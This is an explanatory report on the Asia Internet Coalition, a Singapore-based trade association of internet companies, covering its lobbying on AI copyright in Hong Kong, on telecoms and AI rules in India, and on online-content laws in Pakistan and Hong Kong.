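# The Asia Internet Coalition and its lobbying on AI and internet regulation in Asia-Pacific

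## What the Asia Internet Coalition is and how it works

The Asia Internet Coalition (AIC) is a trade association in Singapore through which Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and other internet companies put their views to governments across the Asia-Pacific. Most of its output is written comments to governments, called submissions, which are usually filed while a draft law or rule is open to public consultation. It also writes to ministers, publishes reports and hosts a yearly forum. Its public archive covers nineteen countries and territories, including Australia and Vietnam. The archive has thirteen subject headings, including artificial intelligence and older concerns such as competition, content, telecoms and tax.

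### Founding and membership

The Asia Internet Coalition says it was established in 2010. It launched publicly on 14 June 2011 at eBay's offices in Wan Chai, Hong Kong, where the government's chief information officer gave the keynote speech. The companies most likely formed the body in 2010 and announced it the following summer. eBay's *Steven Liew Addresses Communication Literacy Seminar in Singapore* (2012), an account from a founding member, also dates the formation to 2010.

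eBay, Google, Nokia, Skype and Yahoo founded the coalition and chose John Ure, a telecoms researcher at Hong Kong University, to lead it. In its launch press release, the Asia Internet Coalition (2011) said the five companies had "a commercial interest in, and a philosophical commitment to, the open Internet". eBay's notice from the same day, *The Asia Internet Coalition launches in Hong Kong* (2011), uses the plainer term "industry lobbying group".

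Membership changed quickly. By October 2012 eBay's list of members included Facebook and no longer included Nokia. Eight months later, *Comments on the Proposed Business Operation of the DNC Registry* (Ure, 2013) named eBay, Facebook, Google, Salesforce and Yahoo, so Skype had left and Salesforce had joined. In August 2024 the Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau (2024) named Grab, Meta, Apple, Amazon, Google, Yahoo, Rakuten, X and LinkedIn. Those nine were only part of the membership, since an open letter the coalition had just sent to Malaysia's prime minister at first represented 17 companies, according to Malaysiakini's *Social media licensing* (2024). APrIGF's *Jeff Paine*, an undated speaker profile from the Asia Pacific Regional Internet Governance Forum, lists Uber with Meta, Google and Grab. The 2024 list is now more than two years old, and companies may have joined or left since.

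Seven of the nine companies on it are American. The other two are Grab, the Singaporean ride-hailing and delivery company, and Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer.

### Who runs it

Jeff Paine, the managing director, runs the coalition from Singapore. Its website lists one other member of staff, Sarthak Luthra, whom submissions name as the secretariat's contact. Above them is an executive committee, made up of a chair, a vice-chair and a treasurer, which steers the association on public policy. The coalition holds nominations for the committee every year. Steven Liew, head of government relations for Asia-Pacific at eBay, a member company, sat on the board at the launch and became chair in 2012, according to Access Partnership's *The Internet and Your Business*, the programme of a March 2014 forum in Singapore.

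Paine came to the job from corporate government relations. AmCham Singapore, the American chamber of commerce there, lists him as a former head of government relations for Southeast Asia at Visa, and before that as a director at Microsoft responsible for sales through partners that served governments. He also has a consultancy, PS-engage, which he founded in 2014 to help companies deal with governments. *Jeff Paine*, a speaker biography from the International Institute of Communications, describes its clients as top IT, e-commerce, finance and payments companies. The biography also lists him on a tax feedback panel at Singapore's revenue authority, and the AIC lobbies on digital taxation, among other subjects.

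The coalition and the consultancy, PS-engage, have the same head, Jeff Paine, and do the same kind of work for overlapping industries. Competition Policy International's *Jeff Paine* calls PS-engage "his own" firm, which suggests that it does not belong to the AIC. Neither that profile nor the Institute's mentions a contract between the two, shared staff or a common client. The firm's directory entry, AmCham Thailand's *PS-Engage Global Government Relations Pte. Ltd*, does not mention the coalition, and neither does AmCham Singapore's profile of Paine. None of these profiles names a client, so they don't show whether any AIC member also pays PS-engage. A member that did would have a second claim on the attention of Paine, who signs the coalition's letters.

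The arrangement has a precedent. In July 2012, while Ure led the AIC, he was also a director of TRPC, a small consultancy on telecoms policy and regulation, according to Access Partnership's *TRPC Director and AIC Executive Director John Ure quoted on Net Neutrality*. In a newspaper comment reproduced there, Ure warned that broadband operators might be tempted to slow down competing internet services, and said the regulator should prevent it. That position served the interests of Google and Skype, but the quoted passage gives only his TRPC title. TRPC's managing director, Lim May-Ann, also worked with the AIC through the firm. The consultancy supplied an executive director and a secretariat to another trade body, the Asia Cloud Computing Association, "among others", according to the ITU's biography of a fellow director, *Dr. Peter Lovelock*. It may well have done the same for the AIC, though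 the biography does not name it. Small associations often rent staff this way, which is cheap but makes it harder for an outsider to tell whom the director is speaking for.

The coalition discloses very little about its finances. Its description of itself gives no membership fee or budget, and does not explain who must approve a position before it goes out in the members' name. The executive committee "steers", but it is unclear whether it votes on each text or whether a single member can block one. Unanimous consent appears not to be required, since Grab said the coalition had neither informed nor consulted it about the 2024 letter to Malaysia, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

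### How it lobbies

Usually, a ministry or regulator first publishes a draft and invites comments by a deadline. The member companies and the secretariat then privately agree on a text, and the coalition files it. A telecoms case in India shows the format and style of argument of such a submission.

On 11 July 2024 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published a consultation paper on which services should need authorisation under the country's new Telecommunications Act. In the first round of responses, the telecom companies Reliance Jio, Vodafone Idea and Bharti Airtel argued that the regime should cover "over-the-top" communication services, meaning apps such as WhatsApp that carry calls and messages over an internet connection provided by someone else. Their slogan was "same service, same rules". TRAI then allowed parties to respond to one another, and the AIC did so on 16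 August. *Asia Internet Coalition (AIC) Industry Counter Comments on Consultation Paper* (Paine, 2024) contains a short, courteous cover letter and an annex summarising the telecom companies' arguments by theme, with a reply to each.

He answered the slogan by saying that the services differ. Telecom operators control the network and can acquire spectrum and telephone numbers, which the apps cannot, while the apps offer group chats, document sharing and payments. In response to the complaint that the apps use the operators' networks for free, he said that people buy data to use apps. He cited Indian figures showing that between 2012 and 2022, average monthly revenue per wireless user rose from 98 to 141 rupees and data revenue per user grew about 5.6 times. These figures support his case less than he suggests. Data revenue multiplied, but total revenue per user rose only 44 per cent in ten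 years, before adjusting for inflation. That is roughly what one would expect if apps had been replacing paid calls and texts, although a price war among the operators could produce the same pattern.

Paine's legal argument is stronger. After Parliament passed the bill, the telecoms minister at the time said it did not cover over-the-top services. Paine argued that TRAI's terms of reference did not cover them either, and therefore asked the regulator to leave the matter alone.

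He added that the apps already have a regulator, because Indian law treats them as intermediaries. An intermediary is a company that carries or hosts what other people post, such as a social network, a messaging service or a search engine. Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act gives intermediaries a safe harbour, which protects them from liability for their users' content if they meet set conditions. These include obeying government takedown orders and acting against about eleven categories of prohibited content. Much of the AIC's work concerns these conditions, since a platform that loses its safe harbour could have to answer in court for any of millions of posts. The coalition used to ask for more. *Asia Internet Coalition* (Ure, 2013), a set of slides for a conference in Seoul, called for "no intermediary liability". Eleven years later, Paine cited a conditional safe harbour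 as evidence that the apps had enough rules.

The cover letter to TRAI closes with an offer to continue "directly through discussions". Such discussions leave no documents, so the published record probably understates how much lobbying goes on and gives little evidence of its tone in private.

Submissions make up most of what the coalition publishes. Of twelve items in its archive from August and September 2023, nine are submissions or comments on drafts, addressed to seven countries. They include responses to a New Zealand paper on biometric information and Australia's discussion paper on responsible AI. The other three are a letter to Pakistan's prime minister, a media statement and a report. The coalition can follow a submission with a public statement. In August it filed comments on Bangladesh's draft Cyber Security Act with the government, and in September it issued the media statement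 on the same subject.

The AIC's letters to ministers tend to be sharper than its submissions, and submissions on technical drafts seldom get the same kind of press coverage. The AIC has written such letters since its early years. In July 2013 it told Singapore's communications minister that revised internet rules had "negatively impacted Singapore's global image as an open and business-friendly country". The Star (2013) interpreted the letter as the first sign that Singapore's success in attracting large internet companies was not assured.

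Reports work more slowly, by supplying figures and arguments for later use. Ure's slides cite one that the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, produced for the coalition. More recent titles on the coalition's home page deal with private messaging, short-term rentals and data localisation in Pakistan. Data localisation, a legal duty to store or process data inside the country, is expensive for a company that serves many countries from a few data centres. A report that a trade association pays for or publishes is advocacy, whoever does the research, and its estimates need checking against independent ones.

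The Asia Internet Coalition's Online Safety Forum brings together officials, companies and campaigners. *GNI at the Asia Internet Coalition Online Safety Forum, Singapore* (Aung, 2024) describes the December 2024 forum, a two-day event on online safety and fraud. Aung works for the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a body in which technology companies and human rights groups discuss free expression and privacy. GNI took part in a panel at the forum on intermediary liability, AI moderation and age checks.

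### Why companies object through an association

A company with an office, staff and customers in a country has reasons not to quarrel with the government alone. The ministry that drafts a platform law may also issue the company's licences or buy its cloud services. An association can state the objection in general terms and spread the blame among its members. It can also pay to track draft rules in nineteen jurisdictions, which would burden even a large firm's regional team and be impossible for a smaller member.

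A joint submission can also make a request look less self-interested. In June 2013 the AIC commented on Singapore's plan for a Do Not Call registry, a list of telephone numbers that marketers must not ring. Ure calculated that checking every Singapore number once a month would cost a firm S$764,640 a year, against US$15,962 for access to the far larger American list. He also urged the regulator to help small merchants by accepting other means of payment "such as PayPal". eBay owned PayPal at the time, and eBay's Liew chaired the coalition. From eBay alone, the request would have read as a sales pitch. That does not make it bad advice, but readers need the member list to weigh it. The 2013 submission included one, whereas Paine's 2024 cover letter to TRAI, written on behalf of "the Asia Internet Coalition (AIC) and its members", names none of them.

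The companies give up some control in exchange for this cover. A joint text has to suit firms that compete with one another and do not all face the same rules, and a member may have its name attached to a dispute it would have avoided.

### Other trade bodies in the same field

On its home page, the Asia Internet Coalition claims to be the only trade body that speaks "exclusively" for "leading global internet companies". The word "global" doesn't describe Grab well, since its business is in Southeast Asia. The claim also depends on the word "exclusively", because several other associations with overlapping memberships comment on the same Asian rules. The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) is a national body that works on Indian policy and has many Indian companies among its members. BSA, also known as the Software Alliance, represents makers of business software and works worldwide.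 The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is based in Washington, and its members include companies other than internet platforms.

The same companies can back several of these groups, so it is easy to credit one group with another's position. For example, CCIA's *New Economic Report Finds Dynamic Competition Across the GenAI Stack in APAC* (2026) publicises a study by the consultancy RBB Economics. The study drew on six case studies and found that the region's generative AI market looks healthily competitive, partly because customers can switch suppliers at low cost. Google or Amazon would no doubt like an Asian competition authority to accept that conclusion, but CCIA put the study forward, so it is not evidence of what the AIC has asked for.

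## What the coalition asks governments to do about AI

The AIC's fullest statement on AI concerns copyright. In the summer of 2024 the Hong Kong government consulted the public on how its Copyright Ordinance should deal with generative AI. In its submission, the AIC asked for broad freedom to train such systems on other people's work. It has also filed comments on a general AI law in Taiwan, but it has no known filing on most of the AI rules that Asian governments have adopted since 2024. Its staff may have spoken to officials about those rules in private, or its members may have worked through another association.

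### The Hong Kong requests

To train a language model, a developer copies huge quantities of text and uses them to adjust the model until it predicts text well. Copying a copyrighted work normally requires the owner's permission. A text and data mining (TDM) exception lets people copy works for computer analysis, including AI training, without that permission.

The AIC asked for a text and data mining (TDM) exception that covers commercial use. Some countries limit theirs to non-commercial research, which would be of little direct use to Google or Meta. The AIC also opposed compulsory licensing, under which rights holders can't refuse to let developers use copyrighted works. Developers must account for what they use and pay for it, usually at a rate that a public body sets.

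The coalition preferred that Hong Kong not let copyright owners opt out of having their works used for AI training. If Hong Kong insisted on allowing opt-outs, the AIC wanted only machine-readable ones to count. The practical case for this is good, since a program that collects millions of web pages can follow a standard signal in a site's code but can't reliably interpret a sentence in its terms of service. But the rule would put copyright owners at a disadvantage, because a novelist, for example, can't add the signal to sites that carry her book but that she doesn't control.

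The last two requests concern a model's output. The AIC wanted the person who deliberately prompts infringing output to be liable for it, and it wanted a safe harbour for developers. This follows the logic of the safe harbour for intermediaries, which fits AI less well because a social network's users write their own posts, whereas a model generates text using parameters the developer set. Together, the two requests could also leave a copyright holder with nobody to sue. If a user innocently asks for a poem and the model reproduces someone else's, the user has not deliberately prompted infringement, and the safe harbour may protect the developer, depending on the conditions attached.

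### Singapore, Japan and the threat of moving

The AIC cited Singapore and Japan as models for copyright exceptions. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis", including for commercial purposes, and contracts cannot override this right. Copyright owners cannot opt out. The user must have lawful access to the work and may share the copies only for limited purposes, such as checking results. Japan's exception, in force since 2019, covers uses whose purpose is not to enjoy the expression in a work, unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

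The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (2026) examines what counts as computational data analysis under Singapore's exception, including the use of a work's expressive elements, and recommends reforms. The Academy talked to Microsoft and the Business Software Alliance as well as to broadcasters and book publishers. A government that copies the 2021 text now may be adopting wording that Singapore later amends.

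The coalition also warned that developers may train their models abroad if Hong Kong's law is too strict. The point is legally sound because copyright law applies country by country. The photo agency Getty Images sued the image-model company Stability AI in London, but dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom.

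It's much less clear that copyright law determines where companies train their models. They also need chips, electricity and engineers, and at the time of the consultation the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to Hong Kong. The AIC's American members were unlikely to train their largest models there whatever the Copyright Ordinance said. A Hong Kong exception was probably more useful to them as a precedent to show other governments than as permission to train in Hong Kong.

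### Do models store their training data?

In support of its case, the AIC said that models do not store the data they are trained on. On that view, copying is only a temporary step in training, and the finished model contains no copies of the works. If the claim is wrong, a company that distributes a model may be distributing copies, which an exception for analysis might not cover.

The AIC is right in one sense. A model is a long list of numbers and doesn't contain a folder of documents. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or some 60 terabytes of text at four characters per token. The 70 billion parameters of the mid-sized version take up about 140 gigabytes, less than a four-hundredth of that, so the model can't hold all of its training text word for word.

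A language model can store some of its training text, though. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) cut books into passages of 100 tokens, gave a model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. For about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had at least an even chance of doing so. An even chance of getting all 50 tokens right requires an average probability of about 98.6 per cent per token, which is too high to be explained by luck or by imitating Rowling's style. The models had memorised little of most of the books tested.

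Some commercial chatbots can reproduce most of a book, despite having filters that a downloadable model lacks. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots by supplying the opening of a book and repeatedly asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77 per cent of the first Harry Potter book nearly verbatim, and xAI's Grok 3 about 70 per cent, without the researchers bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost 96 per cent after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4 per cent. Newer models have replaced all four and may behave differently.

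The AIC's claim is false as a general statement, and two of the models that disprove it come from its members Meta and Google. The AIC made the claim in 2024, before these experiments, but it had reason to be more careful because researchers had been extracting memorised text from language models since at least 2021.

Courts have disagreed, partly because they considered different models and different evidence. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI, after ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in reply to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics memorised in the model were themselves copies, and that Germany's text and data mining exception did not cover them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in the Getty case that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not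 store the photographs. In California, Meta won a case in June 2025 brought by authors whose experts could extract no more than about 50 words of their books from Llama. That fits the research fairly well, since models memorise much of a few very famous works but little of most others.

The Munich ruling also conflicts with the AIC's position on AI output. The judges held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics its model produced and rejected its argument that responsibility lay with the user who typed the prompt.

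### What Hong Kong has decided

The Hong Kong government presented its conclusions to the Legislative Council on 18 February 2025. It proposed a TDM exception, and The Standard's *Public backs copyright exemptions to boost AI development* reported that the exception would cover both commercial and non-commercial use. The government had received 62 written submissions, including input from 24 copyright holders. It defended the commercial scope as closer to what the market needs and cited the European Union, Japan and Singapore as examples, two of which the AIC had also used.

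The coalition did less well on the conditions. According to the legal news site LexBlog, the proposal requires lawful access and records of sources, and allows copyright owners to opt out. The exception also does not apply where a licensing scheme exists. This last condition may prove the most expensive for developers. Hong Kong would not impose a compulsory licence, but publishers could set up their own scheme, which would remove the exception for the works it covers. The government also chose to leave liability for AI output to existing law, so the plan does not include the safe harbour for developers.

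Copyright owners wanted much more. The Standard's *AI exceptions set for copyright laws* quotes the legislator Kenneth Fok as saying that the education and publishing sector expected an "opt-in", under which developers would need approval before using a work. David Wong, the director of intellectual property, replied that owners are responsible for protecting their own rights and can bring civil claims. This is hard if owners can't see what a company trained on, which is presumably why the proposal includes records of sources.

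The AIC returned to the subject in May 2025 with its *Feedback on the Proposed Enhancement of the Copyright Ordinance* (2025). The title does not indicate whether the coalition was satisfied with the February compromise or still opposed the conditions. The video industry was still arguing its side at the end of the year in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the exception by the Asia Video Industry Association (AVIA).

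The Hong Kong government had planned to introduce a bill in the first half of 2025. The University of Hong Kong's *Text and Data Mining (TDM) Exception* (2025) notes that it had announced nothing further by the legislature's last regular meeting that year. The subject may now be part of a wider review of AI law. On 2 December 2026 Hong Kong's justice secretary said that a working group had made a first review of more than 600 existing laws and that the government was considering new or amended legislation on AI, according to Eastmoney's *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规 已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026).

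### India

India has changed course on AI several times since 2024. The AIC has no known filing or public statement on any of the steps described below, which is a little surprising because it regularly files on other Indian rules.

On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued an advisory that told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users an "under-tested" or unreliable AI model, and to label any such model as fallible. The ministry had published no draft and set no deadline for comments, so the AIC could not follow its usual procedure of commenting on a draft. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but kept the warning labels.

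MeitY then moved more slowly. On 6 January 2025 a subcommittee published a report on how India should govern AI, and outside groups commented on it, including the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation. According to the Press Information Bureau, the ministry set up a drafting committee in July and told it to draw on existing laws. MeitY published the resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November. They rest on seven principles, which the ministry calls sutras, including "Innovation over Restraint". *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), a summary by the law firm AZB & Partners, describes a mix of new institutions, voluntary measures and technical tools.

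The AIC's members could comfortably accept voluntary measures, but these may not last. Nadkarni reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that by August 2026 the government had begun consulting on and drafting a dedicated AI law.

#### Labels for synthetic content

While the guidelines were still in preparation, MeitY proposed binding rules on "synthetically generated information", meaning images, audio, video or text made or altered by AI. The draft of 22 October 2025 would have amended the rules that intermediaries must follow to keep their safe harbour. According to Nishith Desai Associates (2025), synthetic content would need a prominent label or a permanent identifier covering at least 10 per cent of it. The largest social networks would also have to ask users whether an upload was synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and make sure that the label appeared.

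Under the draft's 10 per cent rule, a 1,080 by 1,080 pixel image would need a label as large as a strip 108 pixels high across its full width. Audio would need a notice for the first 10 per cent of its running time, which is 6 seconds for a 60-second clip and 6 minutes for an hour-long podcast. The size of the label would not depend on how much of the content was synthetic or whether it could mislead anyone. A fixed proportion is simple to enforce and makes the label hard to hide, but six minutes of warning is far too long, and people who started listening after the notice would still miss it.

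The public attack on the draft came from IAMAI, the Indian internet trade body. Aryan's *AI content norms unimplementable* reports on IAMAI's submission to the ministry and takes the word "unimplementable" from it. The AIC may have been content to leave the subject to IAMAI, but IAMAI's objections are not evidence of the AIC's position.

MeitY published the final rules in February 2026. They replace the 10 per cent minimum label size with a requirement that labels be prominent. They also exempt routine editing, such as colour correction or compression, which the draft's broad wording could have covered.

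In other respects the final rules are tougher. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court or government order, and the limit covers ordinary posts as well as AI-made ones. They must also use technical measures to stop users from making or sharing certain kinds of illegal synthetic content. Freshfields (2026) pointed out that companies had little time to prepare before the rules took effect on 20 February. The exchange was probably a poor one for global platforms, because labelling is an engineering task that a company can finish, while the three-hour limit requires trained staff around the clock and leaves them little time to question an order.

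#### A compulsory licence for training

The central request of the AIC's Hong Kong submission has also met resistance in India. In December 2025 a committee under the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which is responsible for copyright, released the first part of a working paper that proposes a mandatory blanket licence for AI training. Developers could use works they have lawful access to but would have to pay royalties, and owners could not refuse. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) notes that the committee rejected both a free text and data mining exception and voluntary licensing. The AIC has no known filing on this proposal either, and could not have supported it without reversing its Hong Kong position.

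Australia's government had already ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. If India adopts the committee's proposal, two of the region's larger markets will have rejected the kind of exception that Singapore and Japan have, and the AIC will find it harder to present such exceptions as the regional trend.

### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council published a draft AI law on 15 July 2024 and gave the public 60 days to respond, according to K&L Gates' *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024). The consultation overlapped with Hong Kong's, and the Asia Internet Coalition took part in both. The title of its Taiwan submission, *Comments to the public consultation on the draft Basic Law*, shows that it filed comments but not what it asked for.

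Taiwan's legislature passed the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* on 23 December 2025. The Act sets out seven principles, including human autonomy, transparency and accountability, for the government to follow when it promotes AI (Ministry of Digital Affairs). The companies' duties will depend on what follows, and the digital ministry must now develop a system for classifying AI by risk, in line with international practice (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Whether a product counts as high-risk will matter far more to the AIC's members than the wording of the principles, so the more important round of lobbying in Taiwan is probably still to come.

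### Southeast Asia and South Korea

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) chose a voluntary AI guide. In 2023, before its release, officials sent technology companies a confidential draft for comment. The Japan Times named Meta, IBM and Google among the recipients, and described the approach as business-friendly and a setback for the European Union, which wanted other regions to adopt rules like its own. Two of those three companies belong to the AIC, but the newspaper does not describe any role for the coalition. Companies that receive a draft directly may not need an association to comment on it. ASEAN extended the guide to generative AI in January 2025, and the guide still has no means of enforcement, according to *Beyond the Matrix*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

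Vietnam went further and adopted a full AI law on 10 December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026, according to Vietnam Law Magazine. In May 2026 several American-led business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the US-ASEAN Business Council, wrote to the government about the decree implementing the law. In the letter, published by the Business Software Alliance, they noted that existing AI systems get a transition period but new ones do not, and suggested phasing in the duties. Companies such as Google and Amazon would benefit from the change, but the request came from the groups that signed the letter.

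South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes transparency duties for generative AI and safety requirements for the most advanced models, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The AIC has no known filing on the Korean law, the Vietnamese law, Singapore's AI governance frameworks, or the AI rules under discussion in Malaysia and Indonesia.

### Requests that recur

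The titles of the Taiwanese and Australian filings don't show whether the AIC makes the same AI requests everywhere, but much of its Hong Kong submission can be traced to its older work on platforms. The coalition opposed requiring developers to get each owner's permission before training, just as it opposed requiring messaging apps to get authorisation from India's telecoms regulator. In 2013 it called for "no intermediary liability", and the Hong Kong submission similarly asks for a safe harbour for developers, with users responsible for deliberate misuse. Where the coalition accepts a duty, it prefers one that software can carry out, such as reading an opt-out signal.

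The AIC has also long argued by comparing one government's rules with another's. In 2013 it compared Singapore's charges for checking phone numbers with lower American ones, and in 2024 it compared Hong Kong's copyright law with Singapore's. Such comparisons are effective with a government that competes with its neighbours for investment, but they don't show whether the neighbour's rule is fair to the people whose books and songs are in the training data.

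## Its objections to online content and data laws

The AIC's best-known disputes are over laws on what people may post online and where companies must keep their users' data. It argues that such laws drive companies away, give officials too much power over speech, and make data more expensive to store and less secure. It made all these arguments in Pakistan, where a dispute that began in 2020 is still unsettled.

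### Pakistan and the warning that companies may leave

In early 2020 Pakistan's cabinet approved the Citizens Protection (Against Online Harm) Rules. Mendiratta and Barata (2020) write in *Citizens Protection (Against Online Harm) Rules, 2020* that social media companies would have 24 hours to remove content after an order from the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA). They would also have to give investigators decrypted user data. According to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Expresses Serious Concern Regarding Pakistan’s Rules Against Online Harm*, a company that refused could be blocked or fined up to 500 million rupees, then over US$3 million. The government's stated reason was that platforms had been slow to remove anti-Pakistan, obscene and sectarian material.

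In a letter to Prime Minister Imran Khan on 15 February, the Asia Internet Coalition's *AIC’s Representation on Pakistan’s Citizens Protection Rules Against Online Harm* (2020), Paine warned that the rules would "severely cripple the growth of Pakistan's digital economy". He said they would make it "extremely difficult" for AIC members to serve Pakistani users, and that the lack of consultation was making international companies reconsider "their willingness to operate in the country". Mendiratta and Barata describe this as a threat to pull out completely, but Paine's wording was weaker, and he named no company and set no date. The coalition's twelve members that year included Airbnb, Expedia and SAP, none of which runs a social network, so it is doubtful that the rules would have made it extremely difficult for every member to serve Pakistani users.

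Within weeks the government suspended the rules and invited the AIC to a consultation. The PTA's chairman told the coalition that this was partly to "assuage concerns expressed by AIC and other segments of society", according to Business Recorder's *Govt invites social media companies for consultation on Citizen Protection Rules 2020*. Dawn's *Implementation of online rules suspended, says PTA* reported complaints from Pakistani rights groups that the government would not clarify the legal status of the rules, and that without this any consultation was "merely token to deflect criticism". The AIC also asked the government to withdraw the rules formally, since the cabinet had made them and public statements did not repeal them.

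The sceptics were largely right. In November 2020 the government issued new rules, which still gave companies 24 hours to remove content and required them to open an office in Pakistan within nine months. The coalition said the consultation promised in February "never happened", according to Digital Rights Monitor's *Rules will ‘shut Pakistan’s digital economy off’ warns AIC* (2020). That was an exaggeration, because the PTA had published a questionnaire and the AIC had answered it at length in June. The AIC made a better complaint in its December letter to Khan, described in Dawn's *Tech firms seek PM’s support for critical changes to new rules* (2020). The PTA had met the coalition and its members and promised to show them a draft, but the ministry published the finished rules instead.

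Opponents then challenged the rules in the Islamabad High Court, where the attorney general said the government was ready to review them. Dawn's *IT ministry notifies amended controversial social media rules* (2021) describes two concessions in the final version, issued in October 2021. Companies now had 48 hours to remove content, and had to open an office only "as and when feasible". They still had to register with the PTA within three months and appoint a compliance officer and a grievance officer in Pakistan. The PTA could still block a service or impose a fine of up to 500 million rupees. The IT minister, Aminul Haque, said the rules would protect free expression and make it easier for Pakistani users to reach the companies.

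The largest companies stayed in Pakistan but did not register. ProPakistani, a business news site, reported that smaller platforms such as Snack Video and Bigo Live had registered under the 2021 rules, but that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had not, despite repeated directions from the PTA. These larger companies kept serving millions of Pakistanis from regional hubs such as Singapore, according to ISSRA's *Localizing Social Media Networks in Pakistan*. In December 2025 ministers were still telling TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X to open offices. They threatened measures like those in Brazil, which had fined and temporarily blocked X, according to Asghar (2025), in *Govt asks social media platforms to set up offices in Pakistan*.

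Paine's letters had implied that companies would have to comply with the rules or leave Pakistan. In practice, they could stay and ignore much of what the rules required, as long as the government was unwilling to block services so many of its citizens used.

Google opened its first Pakistani office on 18 August 2026, saying it believed in the country's "digital future and its talent", according to Pakistan Link's *‘Big Milestone’: Google’s Local Office Inaugurated in Pakistan* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Talal urges Google to remain sensitive to Pakistan’s ‘specific circumstances’* (2026) reports that a Google delegation discussed the timely removal of content with the minister of state for interior the next day. Members of Pakistan's new social media regulator and the head of its cybercrime agency also attended. In 2020 the AIC had argued that Pakistan should attract offices with incentives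 instead of demanding them. Google may have opened the office to reach the Pakistani market, but six years of official pressure probably also played a part.

In November 2026 Pakistan's interior minister, Mohsin Naqvi, said that platforms would also have to register and name a representative with authority to respond to concerns, according to *Pakistan plans registration for social media platforms and major content creators* (Raza, 2026). He gave no timetable. *Pakistan's New Social Media Regulator Still Has No Budget or Office* (Nasir, 2026) reported in July that the new regulator had not yet begun operations.

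### Hong Kong and the liability of local staff

The AIC gave a similar warning in Hong Kong in 2021, but softened it considerably within days. The dispute was over doxxing, which means publishing someone's personal details so that others can harass or threaten them. Doxxing had surged since the protests of June 2019. The privacy commissioner could only ask platforms to take the material down, and they had removed about 70 per cent of the links, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Report of the Bills Committee on Personal Data (Privacy) (Amendment) Bill 2021* (2021). The government wanted a new criminal offence and binding removal notices. Officials told legislators in May that they might prosecute the local staff of an overseas platform that failed to comply.

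In *Industry Response on the Proposed Amendments to Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance*, a letter of 25 June to the commissioner, Paine (2021) objected that these employees usually had no control over what appeared on the platform, and that the threat of prosecution would lead companies to delete posts with little or no review. Both points are reasonable. Companies could avoid the penalties by obeying the notices, however, so he was wrong to write that the "only way" to avoid them would be to "refrain from investing and offering their services in Hong Kong". His real difficulty was that a company would have to obey even a mistaken notice during its appeal, which could take a very long time.

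On 5 July the Wall Street Journal reported that Google, Facebook and Twitter had threatened to stop serving Hong Kong. The AIC called the report inaccurate and said that no member planned to leave, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Reports of tech giants threatening to leave Hong Kong over privacy law* (2021). The government made use of this denial the next day in *Doxxing to be effectively regulated* (2021), a statement stressing that the letter gave no individual company's position. Hong Kong's leader, Carrie Lam, said that events would prove the companies' worries wrong. After the AIC's public denial, officials had little reason to offer concessions to keep its members.

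Paine also wrote that he knew of no other Asia-Pacific jurisdiction that had given a statutory authority such powers. The Hong Kong Government's *Letter to Financial Times* (2021) replied that Singapore, New Zealand and Australia also had laws against harmful disclosure of personal data. Both statements can be true, because a country can make doxxing a crime and leave the investigation to the police.

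The coalition met the commissioner's office on 9 July and sent legislators a second submission, *Industry Representation on Hong Kong Personal Data (Privacy) (Amendment) Bill 2021* (2021), in August. The new submission omitted the warning about withdrawal. Paine, who in June had called criminal liability for platforms "completely disproportionate and unnecessary", now called it "a serious penalty" and asked for more clarity on procedure. But his criticism of the bill itself was more detailed. He objected that a person could commit the basic offence without causing any harm, and that the law might become "a tool for censorship". He also questioned the commissioner's power to search electronic devices without a warrant, and asked whether officials could compel a company's employee to help break encryption.

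The legislature passed the bill on 29 September with one change, which protects anyone who obeys a removal notice from civil claims for doing so, according to Conventus Law (2021). The Hong Kong Government's *Government's Proposed Committee Stage Amendments* (2021) attributes the change to a concern raised by a legislator. Disclosing personal data with intent to cause harm, or recklessly, now carries up to two years in prison, and up to five if harm results. The offence still covers "psychological harm", which the AIC had asked the government to remove. A company that ignores a notice faces a fine of up to HK$100,000, and its employees face up to two years in prison.

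The AIC did get an assurance on local staff. The committee's report said the commissioner would not serve notices on individual employees of a Hong Kong subsidiary who were unable to remove the content. The commissioner, Ada Chung, had said much the same in July, according to Global Voices' *Hong Kong will pass a tough anti-doxxing law that may curb* (2021). This dealt with the AIC's most serious complaint, but only by explaining how officials would use the law, without amending it.

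The law took effect on 8 October 2021, and no AIC member appears to have left Hong Kong over it. The coalition was still lobbying there on copyright in 2025.

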